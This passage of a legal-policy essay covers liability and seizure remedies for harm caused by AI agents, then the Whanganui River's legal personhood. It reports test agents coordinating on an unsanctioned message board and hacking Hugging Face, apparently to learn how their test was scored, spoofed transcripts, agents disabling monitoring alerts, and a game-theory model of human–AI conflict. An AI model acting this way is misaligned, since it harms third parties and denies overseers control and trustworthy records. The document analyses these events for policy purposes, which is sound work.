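Developers would need capital to pay such claims, but Zucca warns against copying insurance regulation, which can require enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years, or all but one in 200. A defect expected to cause losses once in 300 years falls outside that standard, so a developer that cut the risk to once in 3,000 years might still have to hold the same amount of capital. Zucca would judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention as well as whether they keep the company solvent.

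These proposals fit the economics of AI better than anything borrowed from shipping, because they don't depend on what a particular agent owns. Their weak point is that a "defect" can be hard to identify. The cold-store agent switched off the cooling to save electricity, and lawyers could argue for years about whether the model, the instructions or the missing alarm was at fault. Full liability could also discourage developers from releasing open-weight models, since they would be liable for every use without being able to supervise any.

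### Whether an agent would mind losing its money

A court might seize an agent's assets to deter other agents, even if the victim recovers little. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this can work only if AI systems have something to lose. Their argument concerns future systems that are at least as capable as humans and whose goals partly conflict with ours. Such a system would expect its owner to shut it down or reprogram it after discovering the conflict, so the threat of a fine or deletion would not deter it further.

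Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI systems as a game in which each side chooses whether to attack. If neither attacks, each scores 3,000. A side that attacks alone scores 5,000 and the other scores nothing. If both attack, each scores 1,000. Whatever the other does, each side scores more by attacking, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Salib and Goldstein would change the game by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. Continued trade would then be worth more than conflict, and a court could punish violations by taking away part of the benefit of trade, in proportion to their seriousness.

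They acknowledge that some of their results depend on the payoffs they chose. They also accept that penalties would fail against an AI system that was powerful enough to attack without losing much and had nothing to gain from trade. To keep property from helping an AI system reach that point, they would forbid actions such as buying weapons or improving its own abilities without human oversight.

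A more basic objection to penalizing today's agents is that a penalty deters only something that anticipates the loss and changes its plans. Seizing the cold-store agent's wallet doesn't change the model's weights, so a new copy with the same instructions may well switch off the cooling again. Leibo and colleagues hope that sanctions will act as corrective feedback, but that would require somebody to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. Even if the agent did respond to money, the size of its wallet would limit the effect, because it would lose the same $40,000 whether it ruined $50,000 or $50 million worth of vaccines.

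Copies weaken deterrence further. Salib and Goldstein suggest that many copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, behave like a single decision-maker. A group of a thousand copies would lose little if a court seized one wallet. The court would have to find and penalise the group, which requires the "thick" identification that Arbel and colleagues describe.

### Preventing ownerless agents

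Many of these difficulties would disappear if no agent could operate without a responsible person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register in which every AI agent is a legal object linked to at least one identified person or company. While an agent worked, software would check its actions against legal rules and could withdraw its authority. Current identity systems for agents, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, help to show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but the paper argues that they can't establish who is legally responsible for it.

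Credentials that expire would keep the register up to date. If the cold-store agent's owner had to renew its access to payments, servers and cooling controls every 90 days, that access would lapse within 90 days of the owner's death. The register's operator could then warn the 300 stores in time for them to find another service, and the accident in the example, a year after the death, would not have happened. But the rule would also shut down useful agents, such as the AI system Leibo and colleagues imagine, which people still trust to settle disputes long after its owner has died. A public trustee could perhaps take over agents like that.

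An agent can still do damage in the weeks before its access lapses, and a registered owner may have no money, so registration needs to be backed by compulsory insurance. Some registrations will also be false. Leibo and colleagues worry about a market in which poor people sell their identities to AI systems, and a country that wanted the fees could run a lax register, as some already do for ships.

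The largest gap is the agent that never registers. It could run an open-weight model on hacked or privately owned computers and deal only with people who don't ask for a certificate. Blycha and colleagues warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability. A claim in rem is still worth having against such an agent, because some of its money may pass through an exchange that obeys court orders. For the rest of the loss, victims would need a fund that doesn't depend on catching the agent. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on motor insurers, compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI agents would compensate the drug company, but operators who had registered and bought insurance would pay for it.

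## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: suing the developer or seizing the agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Like the imaginary cold-store agent, they harmed an outside company without being told to, but this time the public soon knew who ran them.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the break-in in August with Greenblatt, a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents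 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

### The cases against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in San Francisco on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the action is in personam. Bonta relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

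Bonta's other theory is public nuisance, which is interference with a right that a whole community shares. He argues that OpenAI's conduct put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. Governments have had mixed results extending this old doctrine to modern products. A California appeals court accepted it against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected it against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. The claim about misleading statements looks safer because it doesn't depend on treating a software experiment as a nuisance.

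The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case was still in its first weeks in early December.

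Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $3.5 million. If the judge instead counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled, the total would be far larger. But neither the penalties nor restitution would cover Hugging Face's repair costs, because civil penalties go to the government and restitution returns money that a business improperly obtained. To recover those costs, Hugging Face would need its own claim, most naturally for negligence.

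The European Commission has moved more slowly. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI for information about the break-in, and asked Anthropic about tests in which its Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

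The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers dispute this. A fine wouldn't compensate Hugging Face.

### Arresting the agents

Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million, an invented figure, and a statute gave it a lien on the system that broke in, like the lien on a ship after a collision. Hugging Face's lawyers would have to describe what they wanted a marshal to arrest and show that it was in the court's district.

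Claimants looking for something to seize might start with the 700 agents. But an agent under test normally stops when it finishes its task or runs out of time, so these had very probably stopped before any lawyer could have filed a claim. A freighter still exists after a collision, whereas a finished agent leaves only its records and the weights it ran on. Those weights would be on servers that might be in several states and belong to a cloud company.

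Treating the weights as the wrongdoer is also awkward, because about 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack. If some of them ran on the same weights as the 700, the weights don't explain why only the 700 attacked. The instructions, the design of the test and the messages each agent read presumably mattered as well. In *The China*, the court held one ship liable for one pilot's mistake, but arresting a set of weights is more like arresting every ship built to the same plans, including those sailing safely. A legislature could avoid the question of guilt by making the weights collateral for any harm connected with them, which is how the property reading of the maritime lien works.

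OpenAI would then post security, probably within hours. A court following the admiralty rules would normally ask for a little over $5 million, and an unreleased model may be worth far more to its developer. Hugging Face would gain only a guarantee of payment from a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue.

OpenAI has other copies of the weights, so arresting the agents would pressure the company to post security only if the court also ordered it to stop using those copies. The arrest is unnecessary because the court already has jurisdiction over OpenAI and can give that order directly.

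Ship arrest still has one advantage, which is that the ship can be liable even when its owner did nothing wrong. If OpenAI persuaded a jury that it had taken every reasonable precaution, a negligence claim would fail, but a claim against the weights might succeed. However, a legislature could get the same result by making developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), and then the victim could recover more than the weights are worth.

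Neither route helps if the law doesn't compensate the kind of loss involved. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face suffered only financial loss, which often can't be recovered in negligence. A similar rule defeated most of the remaining economic claims over the *Dali*. A lien secures a valid claim, so it wouldn't make an excluded loss recoverable.

### Evidence and shutdown

Seizure might be more useful for finding out what happened. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces METR's statement on the scope of the work and OpenAI's redactions. They depended on the company for access. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to noze, so investigators can't assume an agent's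 record is genuine. METR had already urged AI companies, the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

A court could order OpenAI to preserve the logs, the weights and the software that connected the agents to their tools, and have a neutral expert keep a copy. The expert could then study the copy while the company carries on working, although the same ease of copying makes arrest useless as a way of raising money. Judges already have such powers over parties to a lawsuit, and Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. A company that destroys evidence after receiving such a subpoena risks severe penalties.

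American law has a stronger remedy when a judge doesn't trust someone to obey an order. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can send officers without warning to seize property, including computers and disks, if that is necessary to stop a trade secret from spreading. The applicant must show that the other side would otherwise hide or destroy the material, and must provide security in case the seizure is wrongful. The court then holds the material until a hearing and keeps storage devices off the internet unless both sides agree to connect them. This is quite close to ship arrest for software, although its purpose is to contain information rather than to sell the property. A similar power over AI systems would be useful against an operator likely to delete its logs. It would probably add little against OpenAI, whose managers could go to prison for obstructing an investigation.

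To stop agents from running, a court would normally order the company to switch them off. The order would be only as effective as the company's control over the agents. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a company couldn't tell whether its agents had stopped, a judge might want outsiders to cut the power or the network connection. They would still need OpenAI's engineers to show them which machines to disconnect.

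### Making the developer pay directly

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if they refuse. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This addresses one of the problems that ship arrest was meant to solve, that of a defendant based abroad.

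Hugging Face would get nothing from the directive, because only human beings can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work at all. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, and OpenAI was still testing these models. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a conversation prompted partly by harm that agents had caused during testing.

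In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act fits the facts much better. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was a third party and the attack was unintended. If the Act works as described, Hugging Face's lawyers wouldn't have to decide whether the weights, an agent or the message board was the wrongdoer, because OpenAI would be liable for all of them.

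Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the bill in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. That power would take effect almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's other measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and a new liability rule probably wouldn't cover an attack from July 2026.

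Other proposals also target people and companies. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would remove some obstacles outsiders face in suing an AI developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has drafted a model state law that treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else has substantially altered the model. Its separate strict-liability bill would let victims sue and would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses, according to the institute's summary. Like any claim in personam, claims under these rules depend on the developer being within the court's reach and able to pay.

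### If the facts were different

Suppose first that anyone could download the weights, but OpenAI had still run the agents itself. Arresting the weights would be pointless even as a threat, because OpenAI could download them again. Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI would be as strong as before. If a customer had run the agents instead, Hugging Face could sue the customer, and might also have a claim against the developer under a rule like the Future of Life Institute's. The EU directive would be less help to an individual victim, because it excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity.

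Now suppose the weights were secret but the company that ran the agents was bankrupt, with $20 million in assets and $100 million in debts, including the $5 million it owed to Hugging Face. If the creditors ranked equally, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so Hugging Face would get $1 million. With a lien on weights worth at least $5 million, Hugging Face could be paid in full. The other creditors would then share $15 million against debts of $95 million, or about 16 cents on the dollar. Some of them might be employees or other victims.

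The lien would make this difference without Hugging Face needing a marshal to seize anything. An American bankruptcy filing automatically stops most creditors from seizing the debtor's property. The bankruptcy court would sell the weights and decide which creditors to pay first. A legislature that wanted to protect victims could simply rank their claims higher, though compulsory insurance would protect them without taking money from the other creditors.

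Seizure becomes much more useful if nobody knows who runs the agents. Hugging Face would then have no operator to sue, no company to receive an order to preserve the logs, and nobody to switch the agents off. It could still ask a court to act against the servers, accounts and internet addresses the agents were using.

Microsoft has done something similar against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In 2011 it sued the unknown operators of Rustock, which sent enormous amounts of spam, as "John Does". A federal court let Microsoft and US marshals seize the servers that controlled the botnet from hosting companies in seven American cities. Rustock stopped sending spam, and Microsoft could search the servers for clues to who ran it. A few months later the company offered $250,000 for information about the operators.

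The claim was in personam, although the court ordered property seized, so even this use of seizure doesn't require treating software as a defendant. The seizure worked because Rustock depended on a limited number of control servers. An agent with copies in many countries would be harder to stop. Hugging Face could get compensation from the agents only if they owned something. A court could freeze a wallet while investigators looked for the operator, then pay Hugging Face from it if they found nobody. But agents like those in the July test would leave only rented servers and logs.

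## The Whanganui River and its two guardians

The Māori tribes of the Whanganui River, on New Zealand's North Island, asked for well over a century to regain authority over their river, whereas someone who arrests a ship usually wants money. New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled the tribes' claim by making the river a legal person, so they and the Crown (the New Zealand state) did not have to agree on which of them owned it.

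### The claim and the compromise

In 1840 Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which promised Māori undisturbed possession of their lands. The Whanganui tribes, or iwi, regarded the river as a living ancestor whose water, bed and banks formed one whole. The Crown treated it as a shipping route and a source of gravel. From the mid-1880s the Crown removed eel and lamprey weirs, which had supplied much of the iwi's food, so that steamboats could pass. Courts convicted people who tried to protect the weirs. A 1903 statute declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown.

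*Reimagining riverine rights* (Choi, 2025) reports that the iwi petitioned Parliament in 1873 and 1887. From 1938 to 1962 they fought one of the longest cases in New Zealand's legal history. They could not claim the river as a whole under English law, so they had to claim the bed alone. Several rulings found that they had held the bed in 1840, but they eventually lost. Without consulting them, the government later built the Tongariro Power Scheme, which diverts water from the headwaters to generate electricity. In the 2017 Act, the Crown admitted that this breached the Treaty and apologised.

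In 1999 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty, reported that the iwi had possessed the river in 1840 and still claimed rights amounting to ownership. The Crown would not hand it over. Reynecke gives several reasons in *The Braided River of Legal Personality*: the Crown maintained that nobody could own water, it kept conservation land out of Treaty settlements, and the public feared losing access to the river. Legal personhood let both sides settle without deciding who had been right. Their recent model was Te Urewera, a former national park that Parliament had made a legal person in 2014 as part of a settlement with another iwi, Tūhoe.

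In exchange, the iwi gave up their historical claims over the river, which cover Crown actions before 21 September 1992. Choi reports that the Crown paid them NZ$80 million, put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river and provided NZ$1 million to set up the new arrangements. Land claims went through separate negotiations. In September 2026 Parliament approved a settlement with the clans around Whanganui city, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Crown settles with Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui* (2026). That settlement also includes NZ$30 million, but the money is compensation for the clans and is separate from the river's fund.

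### Two people in one office

The legal person is called Te Awa Tupua. Before the Act addresses legal status, section 12 recognises Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and has physical and metaphysical elements. Section 13 sets out four values that express its essence, including a saying of the Whanganui people, "I am the River and the River is me".

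Section 14 gives Te Awa Tupua all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. The two people who jointly hold the office of Te Pou Tupua exercise them, which fits Alexander and colleagues' view that such a legal person is really an organisation. The Act describes the office as the river's "human face" and never calls it a guardian, but the two are guardians in the ordinary legal sense.

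The iwi with interests in the river nominate one guardian. The Minister for the Environment nominates the other on the Crown's behalf, after consulting the ministers for conservation and Māori development. Each side must first tell the other whom it has in mind and invite comments, and the two sides then appoint both guardians jointly. Section 19 requires both guardians to act in the river's interests and consistently with the four values, so the Crown's nominee is not there to represent the Crown.

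Section 19 also lists the guardians' work. They speak for the river, protect its health, look after its land, run its fund and report to the iwi. They can take part in any official process where the law allows it, such as a hearing on a proposed dam.

Under Schedule 3, guardians serve three-year terms and can be reappointed. Since a 2022 amendment, a guardian whose term expires stays on until reappointed or replaced. Both nominating sides must agree to remove a guardian, so a minister who dislikes a guardian's evidence at a hearing cannot dismiss them unilaterally. If one seat is vacant, the remaining guardian can act alone in exceptional circumstances. Schedule 3 has no procedure for breaking a deadlock between the two guardians.

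Under section 21, guardians are not personally liable for what they do in the role as long as they act in good faith. Few people would take a part-time post if an honest mistake could make them personally liable. Guardians are still publicly accountable, since they must publish an annual report with audited accounts, which a minister presents to Parliament.

### The advisers, the strategy group and the fund

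A three-member advisory group, Te Karewao, supports the guardians. One member comes from Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, the trust that represents the Whanganui iwi, one from the other iwi with interests in the river, and one from the local councils. If a decision affects only one stretch of the river, the iwi and clans of that stretch add a member. The advisers owe the river the same loyalty as the guardians, but they cannot make decisions for the guardians.

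The strategy group, Te Kōpuka, is much larger, with up to 17 seats, and works differently because its members come from organisations that use or regulate the river.

| Who appoints or is represented | Seats |
|---|---|
| The iwi trust | 1 |
| Iwi with interests in the river | Up to 5 |
| Local councils | Up to 4 |
| Department of Conservation | 1 |
| Fish and Game Council | 1 |
| Genesis Energy, which runs the Tongariro scheme | 1 |
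| Environmental groups, tourism, recreation, and farming and other primary industries | 1 each |

The group tries to reach consensus. If the chair decides that this isn't practicable, 75% of the votes are enough. With all 17 members voting, a proposal needs 13 votes, so any five members can block it. The six iwi and trust members could do so on their own, and the four council members could if Genesis voted with them.

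Its main task is to write a strategy for the river's health. Officials who make decisions under the main planning and conservation laws must have "particular regard" to the strategy, which means they have to weigh it seriously but can still decide against it. The Act required a public draft by about November 2018, 18 months after the settlement date. According to Choi, the group didn't meet until May 2019 and released the strategy in September 2023.

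The fund, Te Korotete, supports the river's health and well-being. Anyone can apply for a grant, and the guardians decide after taking advice from the advisory group. Under section 59, they have to distribute the Crown's NZ$30 million through competitive grants and can't spend it on their own work. They can cover their costs with the income it earns or with donations from others. At a 4% return, the full sum would earn NZ$1.2 million a year, and any spending on lawyers or scientists from that income would leave less of it for grants.

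### What the river owns

The Act gave Te Awa Tupua only the parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned. Private and Māori landowners keep their parts unless they agree to transfer them. The legal definition of the bed includes the airspace above the river and the space that the water fills, but under section 46 the transfer creates no property rights in the water itself.

Much of the Crown's riverbed lay in national parks, reserves and conservation areas. Section 42 restored that status as soon as ownership passed to the river, and powers under the conservation laws apply there instead of the guardians' powers as landowners. Section 16 preserves existing private property rights, and section 46 preserves existing permits, public access and navigation.

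Probably the most important limit on the guardians, also in section 46, is that nobody needs their consent to take, dam or divert water. Suppose a farmer applies to the regional council for a permit to pump irrigation water from the river. If the application is likely to go to a public hearing, the council must tell the guardians about it and consult them before choosing the hearing panel. The council may treat them as an affected party. It must have particular regard to the river's legal status and explain in its decision how it did so. The guardians can argue that the river is already too low, but the council can still grant the permit.

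The guardians may have a stronger position if the farmer wants to set the pump in concrete on riverbed that the river itself owns, because that can require their consent. The Act protects the name "Te Awa Tupua" from commercial use more strictly than it protects the water. A company needs the guardians' written permission to trade under the name, and they can ask a court to stop one that doesn't have it.

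A creditor would find little to take.

| Property | Does the river own it? | Could a creditor take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Water and fish | No | No |
| Riverbed that the Crown used to own | Yes | No |
| Other parts of the riverbed | Only if the owners transfer them | Perhaps, after a transfer |
| Gravel, sand and shingle in the former Crown riverbed | Yes, if the Crown owned them | Perhaps |
| Bridges, jetties and other structures built before the transfer | No | No |
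| The NZ$30 million fund | Yes | Unclear |

Section 43 forbids anyone to sell, give away or mortgage the former Crown riverbed, though the guardians can lease parts of it for less than 35 years. The ban doesn't cover gravel and other minerals, or land that a private owner later transfers to the river. The fund is the only large sum of money on the list. The Act requires the guardians to use it for the river's health, but doesn't expressly shield the fund from creditors.

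The river also has fewer liabilities than an ordinary landowner. Under section 56 and Schedule 5, it is not liable for pollution that dates from the Crown's ownership, for structures and authorised activities that predate the transfer, or for public use of the river. If an old fuel leak is found in the riverbed, any liability the Crown had for it stays with the Crown.

Suppose the guardians build a new jetty on the former Crown riverbed despite an engineer's warning, and the jetty collapses onto boats worth NZ$2 million. None of the exclusions applies, so the river could be liable. The boat owners could not force a sale of the riverbed, but they could try to claim the gravel, any rent from leases and perhaps the fund. If the guardians could not pay, Schedule 5 would require them to notify the iwi trust and two government ministers, who could agree to help but would not have to.

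The Whanganui settlement bars anyone, including the river's own guardians, from selling the riverbed, whereas a ship's creditors can force its sale even when the owner is blameless or absent. Chesterman objects that a judgment against an AI "person" is worthless if it owns nothing. This objection would have little force against the river, because nobody made it a legal person in order to collect from it. But a legislature that wanted to compensate victims of AI systems would gain very little by copying this Act.

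### Who might have divided loyalties

The Crown nominates one of the river's two guardians, and it also profits from its majority stake in Genesis Energy, which diverts water from the headwaters. The duty to serve the river, the rule on removal and the iwi's role in the appointment give the Crown's nominee some independence. But a Crown nominee who wants a second term needs the minister's nomination again after three years, and both nominating sides have to agree on the guardian's pay.

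Schedule 3 has no rule that makes guardians declare a personal interest or step aside because of one, which is surprising for an office that hands out public money. If one guardian is "unable to act" on a matter, the other can act alone, which would work well if a guardian chose to withdraw. A guardian who stayed and favoured a business partner would still breach the general duty to act in the river's interests, but somebody would have to find out and challenge the decision.

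The iwi trust could also face a conflict of interest. It provides the guardians' administrative support under a contract, including help running the fund, and it appoints a member of the advisory group that recommends grants. If a clan with close ties to the trust applies for a grant, the trust's staff may process the application and its appointee may advise on it, though the guardians make the final decision.

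The trust also has its own right to be heard on matters affecting the river, so a council could receive one submission from the guardians and another from the trust that supports them. Choi finds it unclear how their roles differ in practice. According to the Charities Register's *Te Ngakinga o Whanganui Investment Trust*, the body that invests the trust's settlement money can distribute money to the river, Te Awa Tupua, as well as to clans and their meeting places.

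Some of this looks less like a conflict from the iwi's point of view. If the people and the river are inseparable, a guardian who listens closely to the people is doing the job properly. The third of the Act's four values supports that reading, since it gives the iwi and clans a responsibility for the river's health. But the guardians still have to choose between applicants for a limited fund, and the inseparability of people and river gives them no basis for choosing one clan's project over another's.

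Genesis has a seat on the strategy group but no part in choosing the guardians. This division seems sensible, because the company controls much of the upper river's flow and is more likely to cooperate with a strategy it helped to write. But a group seeking consensus has a reason to soften anything it recommends about the diversion. The group also couldn't order Genesis to release more water, because section 46 preserves the company's existing permits. The guardians' arguments about the diversion will matter more when Genesis has to renew those permits.

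### "Instrumentally hollow"

Reynecke (2021, 2022) describes the Whanganui arrangement as "instrumentally hollow", meaning that personhood by itself gave the guardians almost no decision-making power. Councils and government agencies still make the decisions about the river. Under about 25 statutes they must "recognise and provide for" its status, and under others, including most of the main planning law, they need only have particular regard to it. Neither duty removes their discretion. The strategy they must consider comes from the 17-member group, on which the guardians have no seats.

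The Act lets councils hand some of their powers to the guardians. A regional council could, for example, transfer responsibility for boating safety or appoint the guardians to a joint committee. Reynecke asked the government for its records of such committees and found that nobody had appointed the guardians to one. Reynecke questions whether proxy power is useful if it is never used.

This is a little too harsh. The guardians have a real, though narrow, power to control use of the riverbed, and Reynecke accepts that they can ask a court to review a decision that ignores the river's status. A council is also easier to challenge if it must explain in writing how it took the river into account. But Reynecke's main point still holds, and two comparisons in the same article support it.

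The first comparison is with the Waikato River, which is not a legal person. A 2010 statute set up an authority with five members from iwi and five from the Crown, and gave legal force to a vision and strategy document for the river. Councils must change plans that conflict with the document, which also overrides inconsistent national policy statements. *River Iwi Win Landmark Battle for Awa Protection* (Husband, 2026) reports that in June 2026 iwi won an Environment Court case that strengthened protection for the Waikato and its tributary, the Waipā, under that document.

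Te Urewera is a legal person like the Whanganui, but its representative is much more powerful. Its board approves the management plan for the land, issues permits and can make bylaws if the minister approves them. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the board closed Te Urewera to visitors. Tūhoe appoint six of the board's nine members and the Crown appoints three. Most decisions that go to a vote need 80% support, including at least two of the Crown's appointees, so the Crown has kept a near-veto.

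| | Legal person? | What its representatives can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waikato River | No | Set a strategy that councils must follow in their plans |
| Te Urewera | Yes | Manage the land, issue permits and make bylaws, with Crown checks |
| Whanganui River | Yes | Speak for the river, run its fund and control some uses of its bed |

These three cases show that a legislature can grant legal personhood without decision-making power, or the reverse. Reynecke still sees value in the Whanganui's status, because it brings a Māori understanding of the river into the law and may change how New Zealanders think about nature.

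Simon (2026), in *The limits of legal personhood*, is less hopeful, arguing that the state celebrates Māori ideas about the river while keeping the decisions for itself. On this view the office of guardian is part of the problem, because the river can act in law only through people a state process has approved. Giving the guardians a veto over water permits would answer most of Reynecke's criticism but much less of Simon's, because Parliament would still define the office and could take the veto away. Simon wants Māori authority to be a source of law in its own right. A national legislature may never agree to that, but Simon is correct that the Act leaves the Crown's sovereignty untouched.

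### Results since 2017

Choi compared the Whanganui with rivers in Bangladesh and Australia and found that the practical effects of the Whanganui arrangement were hard to establish. Choi lacked public reports or evaluations of how the guardians had managed the fund and what it had achieved, and researchers had rarely examined the guardians' effectiveness. The guardians' annual accounts can show how much money was paid out, but finding out whether a planted bank or a restored wetland improved the river takes a separate study. Choi relied on documents and did no fieldwork, so may have missed things that people on the river know well.

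Choi lists a new cycle bridge and the redevelopment of Whanganui's port among the early outcomes, but neither is evidence that the water is cleaner. Trends in water quality would be hard to interpret even with good measurements, because farming practices, national freshwater rules and rainfall also change from year to year. A useful test would compare the Whanganui before and after 2017 with similar rivers that did not become legal persons. The Act also left existing permits for diversions and discharges in force, which is a reason not to expect a dramatic improvement.

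The better evidence is about how people work together. Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink (2024) examined the port project and the strategy group in *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River*. According to Choi, they regard the strategy as an important achievement because Māori and non-Māori with very different interests wrote it together. That is encouraging, particularly on a river with such a long history of litigation. But a strategy is only a plan, and this one was three years old in September 2026.

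The newest findings come from Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral researcher at Yale. Sindoni spent five months in Whanganui and interviewed about 40 people, including clan leaders, farmers, foresters, councillors, members of Parliament, environmental lawyers and members of the bodies that speak for the river. In July 2026, Sindoni told Te Ao Māori News (*Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood*) that the Act's main effect so far was "a slow cultural shift". Some council officials were reconsidering what they owed the river, and some farmers of European descent were rethinking how they used land and water. Some were curious and others reluctant.

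Sindoni stresses that these results are preliminary. The interviewees had a particular connection to the Act and may be more aware of it than most residents, and people can describe a change of attitude without changing how they farm. The finding is still plausible. If officials must mention the river's status in every relevant decision, some will probably start to take it seriously, and this could happen even if the guardians never win a dispute. Researchers who looked only at court cases or formal powers could easily miss this effect.

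### Changes to the planning system

The Act depends heavily on other laws because its duties apply to officials acting under named statutes. The most important is the Resource Management Act 1991, which governs permits to take water or discharge waste. In December 2025 the government introduced two bills to replace that law, and ministers said the new system would uphold Treaty settlements. The version of the river's Act dated 10 July 2026 still referred to the 1991 law throughout.

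Parliament has updated the list before, amending the river's Act in 2024 when it created a fast-track approval process for large projects. But updating the names of the statutes may not be enough to preserve the river's position. Section 15 requires officials to consider the river's status in a way that fits the purpose of whatever law they are applying. If a new planning law let councils consider fewer kinds of harm or hold fewer public hearings, the guardians would have fewer chances to object, even if the provisions making the river a legal person stayed the same.

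A government can also weaken protection without changing either law. *Waikato Awa Can't Wait* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had decided to defer key freshwater protections until 2032. Tipa Mahuta, an environmental leader of the Waikato-Tainui iwi, warned that the delay could sacrifice years of work on the Waikato, the river with the stronger statute. The Whanganui's guardians can object to such a decision, but the Act gives them no power to stop it.

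## Guardians for the Ganges, the Atrato and the Mar Menor

New Zealand's Parliament let the Whanganui tribes and the Crown each nominate one of the river's guardians. An Indian court made senior officials the guardians of the Ganges and Yamuna, while Colombia's Constitutional Court had the government and the people who live along the Atrato share its guardianship. Spain made three committees the guardians of the Mar Menor, a coastal lagoon, and let anyone sue on its behalf.

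### Three officials in place of parents

The Indian case began in 2014 with a complaint about people occupying government land. In December 2016 the High Court of Uttarakhand, the Himalayan state where both rivers rise, ordered officials to evict the occupiers within twelve weeks. It also banned mining in the bed of the Ganges and told the national government to set up a board to manage the river. In March 2017 the judges learned that the occupiers were still there, and a national official told them that neither Uttarakhand nor neighbouring Uttar Pradesh was cooperating to set up the board.

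In *Mohd. Salim vs. State of Uttarakhand* (2017), the Uttarakhand High Court called this "a sign of non-governance" and gave the district's chief administrator seven days to carry out the eviction or face suspension. Indian courts already treated temple idols as legal persons whose human managers act for them much as a guardian acts for a child. The court extended this reasoning to the two rivers and all their tributaries, giving them the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person.

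The judges named three people to act in place of parents. One was the director of Namami Gange, the national programme to clean up the Ganges. The others were Uttarakhand's chief secretary (its most senior civil servant) and advocate general (its chief lawyer). So two of the three guardians worked for a government the judges had just rebuked for neglecting the rivers.

Officials can make practical guardians because they have staff and legal powers that an outside campaigner lacks, and a court can punish them for disobedience. But the judges also ordered the advocate general to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings. If Uttarakhand had approved a quarry that damaged the Ganges, the same lawyer would have had to both sue the state and defend it.

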